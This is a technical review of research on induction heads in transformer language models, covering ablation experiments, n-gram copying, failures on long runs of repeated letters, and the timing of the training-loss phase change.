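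To find token induction heads, researchers first ran a model on a repeated random sequence and saved each head's output. They then replaced the first copy with different tokens, inserted one saved output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the original next token rose. To find concept induction heads, they used names and phrases instead and measured the probability of the token after the next one. A head that raises this probability probably carries the whole phrase.

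When Feucht and colleagues removed the best token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens. This was likely, given how they chose the heads, though other heads could have taken over. It is more informative that the model could still copy lists of English words. Removing concept induction heads instead made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but it could still copy both kinds of list. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the results of removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

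The difference is visible in longer passages. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b kept the meaning of a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* but changed "comments to" into "comments on" and left out a phrase. Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent single line. Token induction heads therefore seem necessary for copying nonsense and for getting every token right in a long passage, but a model can often reproduce short, familiar text without them.

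### Post-trained models

Further training to act as an assistant could in principle remove a model's tendency to continue raw text. Bajaj and colleagues tested this in base and post-trained versions of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common English words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. The induction rule predicts that the next word will be the one that followed the repeated word in the list. The researchers averaged the results over 5,000 orders to cancel out the effects of meaning.

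Both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen and Gemma gave their highest probability to the predicted word, as did post-trained Mistral. Base Mistral favored repeating the last word, and both versions of Llama showed only a slight preference for the predicted one. Post-training doesn't generally remove the preference, and in Mistral it seems to have strengthened it.

But the preference was weak in every model. With just one induction head removed, post-trained Mistral gave the predicted word a probability of 4.3 percent, Qwen and Gemma gave it about 0.4 percent, and Llama gave it less than 0.1 percent. If the probability were spread evenly over the 500 words, each would get 0.2 percent. These models evidently need more than one matching token to copy confidently, although one is enough in the simplest circuit.

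Removing 100 induction heads cut the probability to 1.4 percent in Mistral, 0.16 percent in Gemma and 0.02 percent in Qwen, while removing 100 other heads usually raised it. But there is some doubt about which heads were classed as induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues report an average prefix-matching score of 0.34 across the heads of base Llama-3.1-8B, which is hard to reconcile with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that only about 3 percent of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reach 0.3.

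Bajaj and colleagues also gave Llama and Qwen ten lists of 14 letters, with the first nine already copied out, and had the models copy the tenth. Both base and post-trained versions did worse without their induction heads than without the same number of random heads. In both experiments, the post-trained models received the same raw text as the base models, so the results don't show what an assistant would do if a user pasted an unexplained list into a chat.

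### Copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi added a separate copying component to language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. An ordinary model has to express every prediction as logits over the whole vocabulary. The new component, called a Copy-Paste head, instead assigns probabilities to earlier positions in the text. It gives each token the total probability of the positions where that token appears. The model then mixes the two predictions:

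p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

The model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, afresh for each prediction, and learns from ordinary text when to rely on copying.

Godey and Artzi compared these models with ordinary ones on random sequences shown twice. When the two copies together were 128 tokens long, ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, while models with a Copy-Paste head had four. Yet the Copy-Paste models that could attend to the whole text copied almost perfectly at every length, whereas ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew.

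At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by guessing evenly among all tokens. The model had trained on texts twice this long, so unfamiliar distances do not explain the failure. Nor do ambiguous matches, since a random block of 1,024 tokens contains only about ten repeated pairs. One possible reason is that a match gets a smaller share of attention in a longer text. Another, suggested by Godey and Artzi, is that ordinary models learn copying poorly because most of the training signal is lost between the vocabulary and the much smaller vectors inside the model. In support, they trained small models to repeat a single symbol. With 512,000 possible symbols, the ordinary model reached 34 percent accuracy, while the one with a Copy-Paste head solved the task.

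So copying does not strictly require the standard circuit, although the Copy-Paste head does much the same job as an induction head. It mainly replaces the last step of the circuit. The rest of the model must still supply information about what came before each earlier token so that the head can choose the right position.

Induction heads are also not sufficient for copying, since the ordinary models had more of them and still failed at long distances. The circuit is enough by itself in a two-layer model built for the purpose, but in larger trained models it competes with everything else that affects the output. The evidence best supports the narrower prediction that an ordinary transformer will continue a random sequence when the earlier copy is fairly close and several tokens have already matched, and that it will mostly lose this ability without its induction heads and the heads that can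 replace them.

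## Where should copying fail, and does it?

The simplest induction head matches only one token, so it should have trouble whenever different tokens have followed the same token. In the sequence *a b a c a*, the last *a* matches two earlier ones. The first is followed by *b* and the second by *c*, and matching on one token doesn't favor either.

Suppose, as in the worked example of *k d p m*, that a match scores 6, everything else scores 0, and full attention to a token raises its logit by 15. The head now puts about half of its attention on *b* and half on *c*, so it adds only about 7.5 to each logit. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so *b* and *c* end up with about 3 percent each, and 50,000 other tokens share the rest. If several heads together added twice as much, *b* and *c* would have nearly 50 percent each. Copying can therefore fail on an ambiguous match either because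 a weak circuit leaves most of the probability on other tokens or because a strong one splits it between the two candidates.

### Matching more than one token

Longer matches resolve many of these ties. In *k a b m a c k a*, the last *a* again matches two earlier ones, but only the first also has a *k* before it. A head that matched on two tokens would copy *b*.

A stretch of n consecutive tokens is called an n-gram. How long the n-grams need to be depends on the length of the string and the size of the vocabulary. In random strings of lowercase letters, with one token per letter, the expected number of pairs of identical n-grams is roughly the number of pairs of positions divided by 26ⁿ:

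| Letters matched | Repeated pairs in 300 letters | Repeated pairs in 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,725 | 19,212 |
| 2 | 66 | 737 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

A head that matched on one letter would go wrong almost immediately, while one that matched on five would usually copy all 1,000 letters without a tie.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by matching n-grams. In their construction, each head in the first layer sees only the last few tokens and spreads its attention evenly over them, so it writes the average of their vectors. The model recovers single tokens by subtracting one average from another:

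token t places back = (t + 1) × (average of the last t + 1 tokens) − t × (average of the last t tokens)

For instance, when t = 2, three times the average of the last three tokens is their sum. Subtracting the sum of the last two tokens leaves the token two places back.

The first layer uses this to give every position a key that lists the n tokens before it and a query that lists the latest n tokens, including the current one. A head in the second layer attends to the position whose key equals the current query and copies the token there. With n = 1, this is the ordinary induction rule.

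At the start of the copy, the model has not yet written the n tokens it needs for a match. The construction therefore labels the first n places in the string and in the copy and matches those labels instead, so even this design copies its first few tokens by position.

The model makes no mistakes as long as no n-gram in the string repeats. For random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the chance of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters, matching six tokens keeps it below 1 percent for strings of 1,000 letters, and matching ten does so for strings of a million. The model's width needs to grow only in proportion to n and to the logarithm of D, so a modest increase in width allows much longer strings. But the theorem covers only the first L tokens that the model writes and doesn't require it to stop there.

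### Do trained transformers match n-grams?

To test whether training produces anything like this construction, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. They then altered test strings so that each contained the same n-gram twice, typically followed by different letters. A model that matches on five letters should be able to copy strings with repeated n-grams of up to four letters, because the letter before the n-gram usually differs between the two occurrences and so distinguishes them. It should start to fail when the n-gram is five letters long.

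Accuracy stayed about the same for repeats of up to four letters and began to drop at five. The model's accuracy on ordinary random strings was also close to that of a perfect 5-gram matcher. This is strong evidence for this kind of matching, because the failure depends on the length of the repeat, which is unrelated to how hard the string looks.

The number five may partly reflect the architecture. Jelassi and colleagues used a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some heads to attending to the last few tokens and gives the others no position information. They tried several numbers of restricted heads per layer, and six worked best. A model with different heads might match on more or fewer tokens.

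The same work also covers state space models such as Mamba, which have no attention. They read a text one token at a time and keep only a summary of fixed size, so they cannot reliably copy a random string that takes more bits to store than the summary holds. In practice, Mamba models fell behind transformers well before this limit. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models were slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text, so being good at prediction is evidently not enough for copying.

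Pretrained transformers also copy a passage less accurately when its words are shuffled, which n-gram matching alone does not predict. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by giving models two copies of a passage and the first word of a third, then having them finish the third copy. Knowledge of language probably helps a model choose between several matches, and shuffling takes that help away.

### Runs of identical tokens

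If a string consists of 300 copies of *b*, matching longer n-grams doesn't help the model tell when to stop. Suppose each letter is one token and the model matches on four tokens. In the original string, four *b*'s are followed by another *b* 296 times and by the end marker once. Matching on ten tokens changes the ratio to 290 to one. The *b*'s that the model has already copied add more matches that favor *b*. Unless the match reaches back to the start of the copy, the matched tokens are the same after 50 letters as after 300.

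The rule therefore predicts that the model will write too many letters and possibly never stop. Stopping at the right place requires something like counting. Counting is difficult enough that Dai and Fan propose it as a basic test of language models in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. In their test, a model counts repeated symbols until it fails.

A model could instead copy by position, looking up the 47th token of the original to write the 47th token of the copy, whatever the tokens around it. This works equally well for strings of random tokens and strings of identical tokens, and the model can stop when it reaches the end marker. Despite its name, pointer arithmetic is a form of context-based copying. It begins by finding an earlier copy of the current token, so repetition disrupts it in the same way.

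Position-based copying is awkward for a transformer, though it sounds simpler. Within one copy, the original token is always the same distance back, but that distance depends on the length of the string. A head that always looks back 300 tokens is therefore useful only for strings of about one length. A general method has to work out each token's place relative to the start of the string and the start of the copy.

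### Tests of leading models

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models have this trouble with repetition. They used three kinds of string: random lowercase letters, runs of one letter that averaged 101 characters, and a single letter throughout. They asked each model to copy 50 strings of each kind at lengths of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 characters.

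The models were Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They were instructed to output only the string, character by character. Stray spaces and quotation marks were ignored, and when a reply had several lines of letters, only the line closest to the right length was scored. A model could therefore add an introduction and still pass, but one wrong or missing letter counted as a failure.

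The models copied random strings almost perfectly, yet sometimes failed badly on long runs of the same letter. The strings compared were the same length, so length alone cannot explain the difference. If the amount of information were the main difficulty, the random strings should have been harder, because 300 random letters take about 1,400 bits to describe, while 300 *b*'s can be described with just a letter and a number.

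In the most striking overrun, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when it should have copied 300 *b*'s. Guo and colleagues had capped replies at 20,000 tokens, which is 80,000 characters at four letters per token, so the model probably continued until it reached the cap, as the rule predicts.

Qwen3.5 also made errors that the rule does not predict. It stopped too early on a string of 300 *i*'s, and it returned nothing for 69 of 250 identical strings, 43 of 250 partly repeated strings, and no random strings. Pure context matching should continue a run. An early stop makes more sense if the model also keeps a rough estimate of how much it has copied, which can be too high or too low. Empty replies are harder to explain this way, because the model has not yet copied anything. Training that discourages repetitive output may cause them, but the experiment did not test this.

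Tokenization complicates the comparison with theory. In one of OpenAI's tokenizers, 300 *b*'s become 75 copies of the token *bbbb*, and 302 become 75 copies plus one *bb*. The run is therefore shorter in tokens than in characters, but the model still has to produce the right number of identical tokens.

The settings also differed in how much the models could reason before answering. Guo and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning, and ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium reasoning. A model that reasons can first count the letters or divide the string into numbered pieces, which would give it distinctive context to match. Results without reasoning are therefore more direct evidence of what the attention heads can do.

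### When extra repetitions stop registering

Guo and colleagues also proved that some transformers, however wide, must fail on long identical strings. The proof relies on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small amount to a large total may leave the total unchanged. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000.

An attention head adds up contributions from all the positions it can see. In a long run of *b*'s, many of these contributions are identical, and eventually adding another no longer changes the rounded sum, so the head's output stays the same. The next layer then also receives identical inputs, and its sums eventually stop changing too. Once this has happened in every layer, the model makes the same prediction after 300 *b*'s as after 299. If it correctly wrote *b* as the 300th letter, it must also write *b* as the 301st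 and as every letter after that. So the model either makes a mistake before finishing the copy or never stops.

The theorem covers transformers whose only position information is a number added to each attention score, provided that this number stops changing beyond some distance. This includes three designs:

- models with no position encoding at all
- Hard-ALiBi, if its restricted heads have short enough windows
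- a version of ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, that computes the penalty by repeated rounded addition

It does not cover ALiBi with the penalty computed directly, or rotary position embeddings, which large language models usually use. So it cannot explain why Qwen3.5 or any other model with rotary embeddings overran.

Even for the models it covers, the guarantee applies only to very long runs. With p-bit numbers and no position encoding, each layer may need up to 2^p repetitions before its sums stop changing. For six layers and 16-bit numbers, that comes to 393,216 tokens. Rounding can stop a sum from changing much sooner. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. But the proof assumes that the model adds contributions one at a time from left to right with the same limited precision. Real hardware often adds them in other orders and with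 more precision. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding.

### How position information changes the failures

Experiments on small models show more clearly what position information contributes. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Nine-tenths of the training strings were either one letter repeated throughout or made up of runs of repeated letters, so the models were trained on plenty of repetition. The table gives the percentage of 1,993-letter strings that each model copied perfectly, including the end marker, averaged over three training runs. The last row is for a two-layer model that they designed to copy by position, tested on strings of 1,992 letters.

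| Position encoding | Random (%) | Partly repeated (%) | Identical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Rotary | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Rotated values (two layers) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Models with Hard-ALiBi, the positional encoding that Jelassi and colleagues had used to show n-gram matching, copied random strings perfectly but failed on most strings with runs, as one would expect of models that rely on local context.

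The rotary and ALiBi models copied most of the partly repeated strings. The runs averaged 101 letters, so matching a few preceding letters could not have located the end of each run. The models must have used some information about position or about the length of the current run. This suggests that they combined copying by context with copying by position, although the accuracy figures don't show how. The position information was not precise enough for a single run of nearly 2,000 letters. On those strings, the standard deviation of the rotary model's accuracy across training runs was 37 percentage points.

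The model with sinusoidal encoding, which adds wave-like position codes to the tokens themselves, did almost as badly on repeated strings as the model with no encoding. A model that has position information must therefore also learn during training to use it to line up the copy with the original.

Rotary embeddings have a particular weakness here because they put no position information into the values. If all positions hold the same value vector, any way of dividing a fixed amount of attention among them gives the same result. Position can still influence the output indirectly, by changing how much attention goes to the markers at either end of the string.

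The design in the last row of the table rotates the values instead. Each head in the first layer can attend to the marker at the start of the string or of the copy, and the value vector it retrieves is rotated by an angle that depends on the distance to that marker. The rotations in the four heads complete a full turn every 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, so together they encode the remainders after dividing the distance by those numbers. A distance of 300 gives the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, and 301 gives 1, 0, 4 and 2. In the construction on which Guo and colleagues based the model, the second layer attends to the original token whose distance is one greater than the current distance. After 300 copied letters, it attends to the end marker at distance 301, and the copying stops.

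No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders, so if trained models copy by these remainders, they should fail at about that length. Guo and colleagues trained them only on strings of up to 2,000 letters, then tested them on longer ones. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, the models copied 98 percent of random strings and more than 99 percent of partly repeated ones. At 5,008 letters, the first tested length beyond the limit, accuracy fell as predicted, to 0.35 percent on random strings and 25 percent on partly repeated ones.

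Guo and colleagues also applied the same rotations to the queries and keys of an otherwise identical model. At 2,000 letters, it wrote every letter of the identical strings correctly but never predicted the end marker in the right place. In random strings, it got only about 5 percent of the letters right, barely better than chance. It had not learned to copy at all, so its failure to stop is weak evidence about induction, even though it looks like the predicted overrun.

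### Length and the limits of the prediction

The induction rule doesn't predict how much an ordinary language model's accuracy should fall as strings get longer. It implies only that longer strings are harder to copy, because they contain more repeated n-grams and because each match gets a smaller share of the attention.

Jelassi and colleagues' results suggest that position encoding affects copying more than repeated n-grams do. They trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. At that length, a perfect 5-gram matcher should still copy about 96 percent of random strings. The Hard-ALiBi model copied almost perfectly, but models with the other encodings became less accurate as strings got longer, and rotary embeddings did much worse than ALiBi or no encoding. Repeats were equally unlikely for all of these models, so they don't explain the differences.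 *Copy-Paste Language Models* also reports that the ordinary language models it tested, which had no separate copying component, copied random tokens less well over longer distances.

Knowing about induction heads may also not be necessary to predict trouble with 300 *b*'s, since people easily lose count when they copy a long row of identical letters by hand. The test with planted n-grams is better evidence for the circuit, because a string with one repeated stretch of five letters looks no harder to a person than one with a repeated stretch of four. Nobody has published the equivalent test for the leading commercial models, so we can tell from their failures on identical strings that they rely partly on local context, but not how much of it they match.

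No one seems to have published a retest of the long runs on models released since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A retest would need to separate copying from other ways of getting the right answer. Guo and colleagues list no code tools among their settings, so the models apparently had to write out every letter. A model that can run code could produce 300 *b*'s with one short command, and we would learn little about its attention heads from its success.

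## Does the circuit explain the sudden drop in training loss?

If models use the induction circuit to copy, their average training loss should drop when the circuit forms, mainly because repeated text becomes easier to predict. Researchers test this by saving snapshots of a model during training and examining each one.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of all 34 of their models, which had between one and 40 layers. To measure in-context learning on ordinary text, they compared the loss early and late in a passage:

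in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

The first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and type of document, so the score mostly reflects how much the next 450 tokens improve its predictions. The positions 50 and 500 are arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

In models with at least two layers, the score started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there until training ended. At a score of 0.15 nats, a model typically gives the correct token 1.16 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, and at 0.4 nats about 1.5 times as much. In the smallest models, the rise came somewhat earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens.

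The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window, and average loss fell faster for a while. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, so this speedup left a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss, so a visible bump suggests that the model's predictions changed on a large share of the text.

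One-layer models never developed induction heads, their in-context learning scores stayed low, and their loss curves had no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first diverged from that of the one-layer model at the phase change.

The final score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. This is partly because the score leaves out the start of the text, where larger models gain most of their advantage.

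### Which tokens become easier or harder

The induction rule also predicts which tokens should change in loss. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Most of the large changes came where the text repeats itself. "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens and occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting the last of the four, "leys".

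The name "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict. Before it first appears, the paragraph uses "Mrs" twice, both times followed by "Dursley". An induction head attends to the start of "Dursley" and raises its probability, which leaves less for "Potter". This is better evidence than the improvement on "leys", since almost any kind of learning could make a repeated name easier to predict. Few explanations other than copying predict that a model would get worse at "Potter" while improving overall.

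Olsson and colleagues point out that one paragraph is only an illustration. For a broader view, they recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and reduced these losses to the two dimensions along which the models varied most. In models with more than one layer, the path traced by successive snapshots turned sharply during the phase change.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from the small models and checked whether the losses on individual tokens moved back toward their earlier values. Removing induction heads tended to have this effect. But in a six-layer model, removing a head that was not an induction head also resembled reversing the phase change, which they list among their unexplained results.

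### The smeared-key experiment

The evidence so far shows only that several things happened at the same time. Olsson and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the architecture in a way that should matter only if their account of the circuit was right.

In an ordinary one-layer model, a key contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues supplied that information by mixing each key with the previous one:

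new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The resulting keys are called smeared keys. In the earlier string *k d p m k d p*, if a perfect match with *p* scores 6 and s is 0.1, the position of *m* gets 90 percent of that score, or 5.4, because *p* comes just before it. The position of the first *p* gets only 0.6. The head can therefore find *m* in a single layer.

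If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so sooner than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way.

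This was a risky prediction. The change that tested it, smearing, adds only 12 trainable numbers to a one-layer model with 12 heads, so the ordinary one-layer model evidently lacked a particular kind of information rather than general capacity. But smeared keys give a head access to pairs of neighboring tokens, which it could use for things other than induction. Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment only on models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which does not rule out other mechanisms in bigger models.

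### Other possible causes

Even the claim that the change was abrupt rests on few measurements for the large models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, taken about 50 million tokens apart. The large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, have only 14 or 15 each, and the number of updates doubles from one snapshot to the next. In those with up to 16 layers, snapshots were taken at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window when the change happened. A much more gradual change could have looked almost the same.

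Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, and every model trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. Something in that text could in principle have caused the change in all of these models at the same point in training. Two results count against this: small models trained only on books went through the same change, and smeared keys changed when it happened even though the text stayed the same.

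The training schedule may have affected the timing of the drop, but it can't be the whole cause. In the small models, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the phase change, which lasted from 1 to 3 billion. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

The hardest alternative to rule out is a shared cause. At some point a model may learn to combine heads in different layers, which could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that also improve in-context learning. Larger models have more heads to combine. In small attention-only models, removing heads one by one showed that nearly all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, so they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context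 learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

Some early changes in language models do not depend on attention. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, Mamba and RWKV. All three first matched the frequencies of single words in the training data, then the frequencies of longer and longer n-grams. From the 80th update on, the log probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher. A fall in loss early in training could therefore reflect the learning of n-gram frequencies. But the test words came from single sentences, where there is little to copy, so the experiment could hardly have detected the phase change.

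*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) examines the order of events more closely in Pythia-14M, a very small open model. The model's public snapshots are too far apart around the critical period, so the researchers retrained it and saved it every 100 updates. They tracked how closely the model's performance on one part of a repeated sequence was tied to its performance on the other. The induction heads' scores began to rise just before these ties appeared. This is the expected order if the heads caused the change, but the result comes from a single run of a model far smaller than any in commercial use.

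### Why the change is abrupt

The change may be abrupt because each part of the circuit is nearly useless without the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* illustrates this with a toy model, which is easiest to follow with one number for each of three parts. Suppose that a, b and c measure how well the parts work, from 0 to 1, and that copying works only as well as their product:

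loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Training adjusts each number in the direction that lowers the loss. The rate at which a grows is then

rate of change of a = bc (1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.01, a grows at a rate of 0.0001. By the time all three reach 0.5, a grows at a rate of about 0.22, which is roughly 2,200 times as fast. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, so learning is fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau.

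To see whether real circuits behave this way, the experimenters trained two-layer attention-only models on a matching task. Each prompt showed two labeled images and then repeated one of them, and the model had to supply its label. At first the model gave equal probability to the two labels in the prompt, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. After a long plateau, the loss dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

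The experimenters then supplied parts of a working circuit from the first iteration and watched the model learn the rest. They call this clamping.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
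| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The plateau mostly disappears when the model has only one part left to learn, as in the toy model. Copying mattered more than earlier work had assumed, since most of that work treated it as easy and focused on matching. A greater variety of images slowed matching but not copying, and more possible labels did the reverse. Either one delayed the phase change.

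A plateau can also last longer when a simpler strategy works fairly well. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learned to predict sequences in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol, with new probabilities for each sequence. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then learned to favor symbols that were common in the current sequence, and only then, quite suddenly, learned to use which symbol had followed which. The experiments suggest that the simpler strategies delayed the last one.

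*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to match items to labels, with all its weights starting at zero. It proves that 19 numbers describe everything the model can learn on this task. In experiments, only three of them grew large, one for each part of the circuit. When only those three could change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

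The proof also gives the order in which the three parts emerge, for a prompt with N pairs of items and labels:

1. Copying comes first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the prompt, which includes a little of the correct label. The model gains by outputting this average, but the correct label makes up only about 1/N of it, so the time needed grows in proportion to N.
2. Matching comes second. Even untrained, the first layer moves a weak trace of each item to its label, and the second layer can start to match on that trace. Two weak signals now multiply, so the time grows in proportion to N².
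3. Attention to the previous token comes last, and quickly, because the rest of the circuit can already use it.

So doubling the number of pairs should make the whole process take about four times as long. The bound depends on the simplified setup, which is very different from a language model trained on web pages.

Even in a language model, the change may be less sudden than it looks on a plot of the loss. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how the heads of a small model responded to repeated patterns over the course of training. The signal from the induction circuit began to grow slowly at around 2,000 updates and grew rapidly only thousands of updates later.

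### A law for the timing

We can know why the change is abrupt without knowing when it will happen. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that uses only the training settings to predict when induction heads emerge. They used 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For each, they plotted the prefix-matching score over training, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point of emergence.

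Models train in updates, and each update uses a batch of B sequences of C tokens. The number of training tokens before induction heads emerge is approximately

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, N is about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. The number of parameters made no detectable difference, which fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes changed at about the same time.

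The table compares the formula with the averages of three runs at six settings.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 |

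With larger batches or longer sequences, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 percent and raises the number of tokens by about 55 percent. Doubling the text per update makes each update more informative, but less than twice as informative.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so even a rough guess at the number of updates would have produced a high correlation. A better test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation, which is still very good given that it uses only two settings,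 both known before training begins.

The formula does less well on the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, which used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. It predicts the change at about 370 million tokens, but the change came between 1 and 3 billion. The slow rise in the learning rate may explain part of the gap. The sequences were also four times as long as any used to fit the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long sequences delay induction heads because a head has more positions to search.

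This would also help reconcile the formula with the proof that longer prompts slow emergence. In the matching task, a longer prompt only adds wrong answers. In ordinary text, a longer sequence also gives the model more tokens to learn from and more repetition, and these benefits seem to outweigh the extra wrong answers up to a couple of thousand tokens.

The bend in the prefix-matching score marks when a head starts attending to the right place, which happens well before the model copies reliably. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second formula for when models start to rank the correct token first. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, it gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times as many as the first formula gives for the bend. Forming induction heads earlier also doesn't guarantee a better model. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of text, the final loss was lowest with 64 sequences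 per batch, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates.

### How much repetition a model needs

Aoyama and colleagues separate two aspects of repetition in the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In *k d p k d m*, the second *k* and the second *d* are repeats, so the frequency is two in six. The second *k* is again followed by *d*, but the second *d* is followed by *m* instead of *p*, so the reliability is one in two.

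Researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of web pages, varying the frequency and reliability of repetition. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 30 percent, but not when the two figures were swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. This fits what the circuit does, because a head that copies after every repeated token is wrong whenever the continuation changes.

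The fitted boundary between success and failure is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Induction heads can form at a reliability of 16 percent when 90 percent of tokens are repeats, but the reliability has to be about 89 percent when only 1 percent are. Close to the boundary, at 10 and 30 percent, they formed only in artificial text that, like natural language, also had categories of similar words and a few words far more common than the rest.

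The boundary does not fit real text exactly. In the web pages that Aoyama and colleagues used, with sequences of 1,024 tokens, the frequency was 46 percent and the reliability about 14 percent. According to the formula, induction heads should have needed a reliability of about 21 percent, yet they formed. Every word in the artificial text was equally likely to repeat its earlier continuation, while in real text a name like "Dursley" does so almost every time and a word like "the" seldom does. A low average may therefore hide many tokens that a model can predict correctly by copying.

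Aoyama and colleagues also varied the amount of repetition in natural text by choosing which passages to include. More repetition made the induction heads stronger and made them develop faster once they had begun to form, but had no clear effect on when they began to form.

### Hastening and preventing induction heads

The most direct way to test the role of repetition is to change how much a model learns from it. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet trained small models and varied the loss weight of the tokens that an induction head could predict. When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they had more weight than usual, the heads formed sooner and ended up with higher prefix-matching scores. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a related method, HAPAX, to suppress copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

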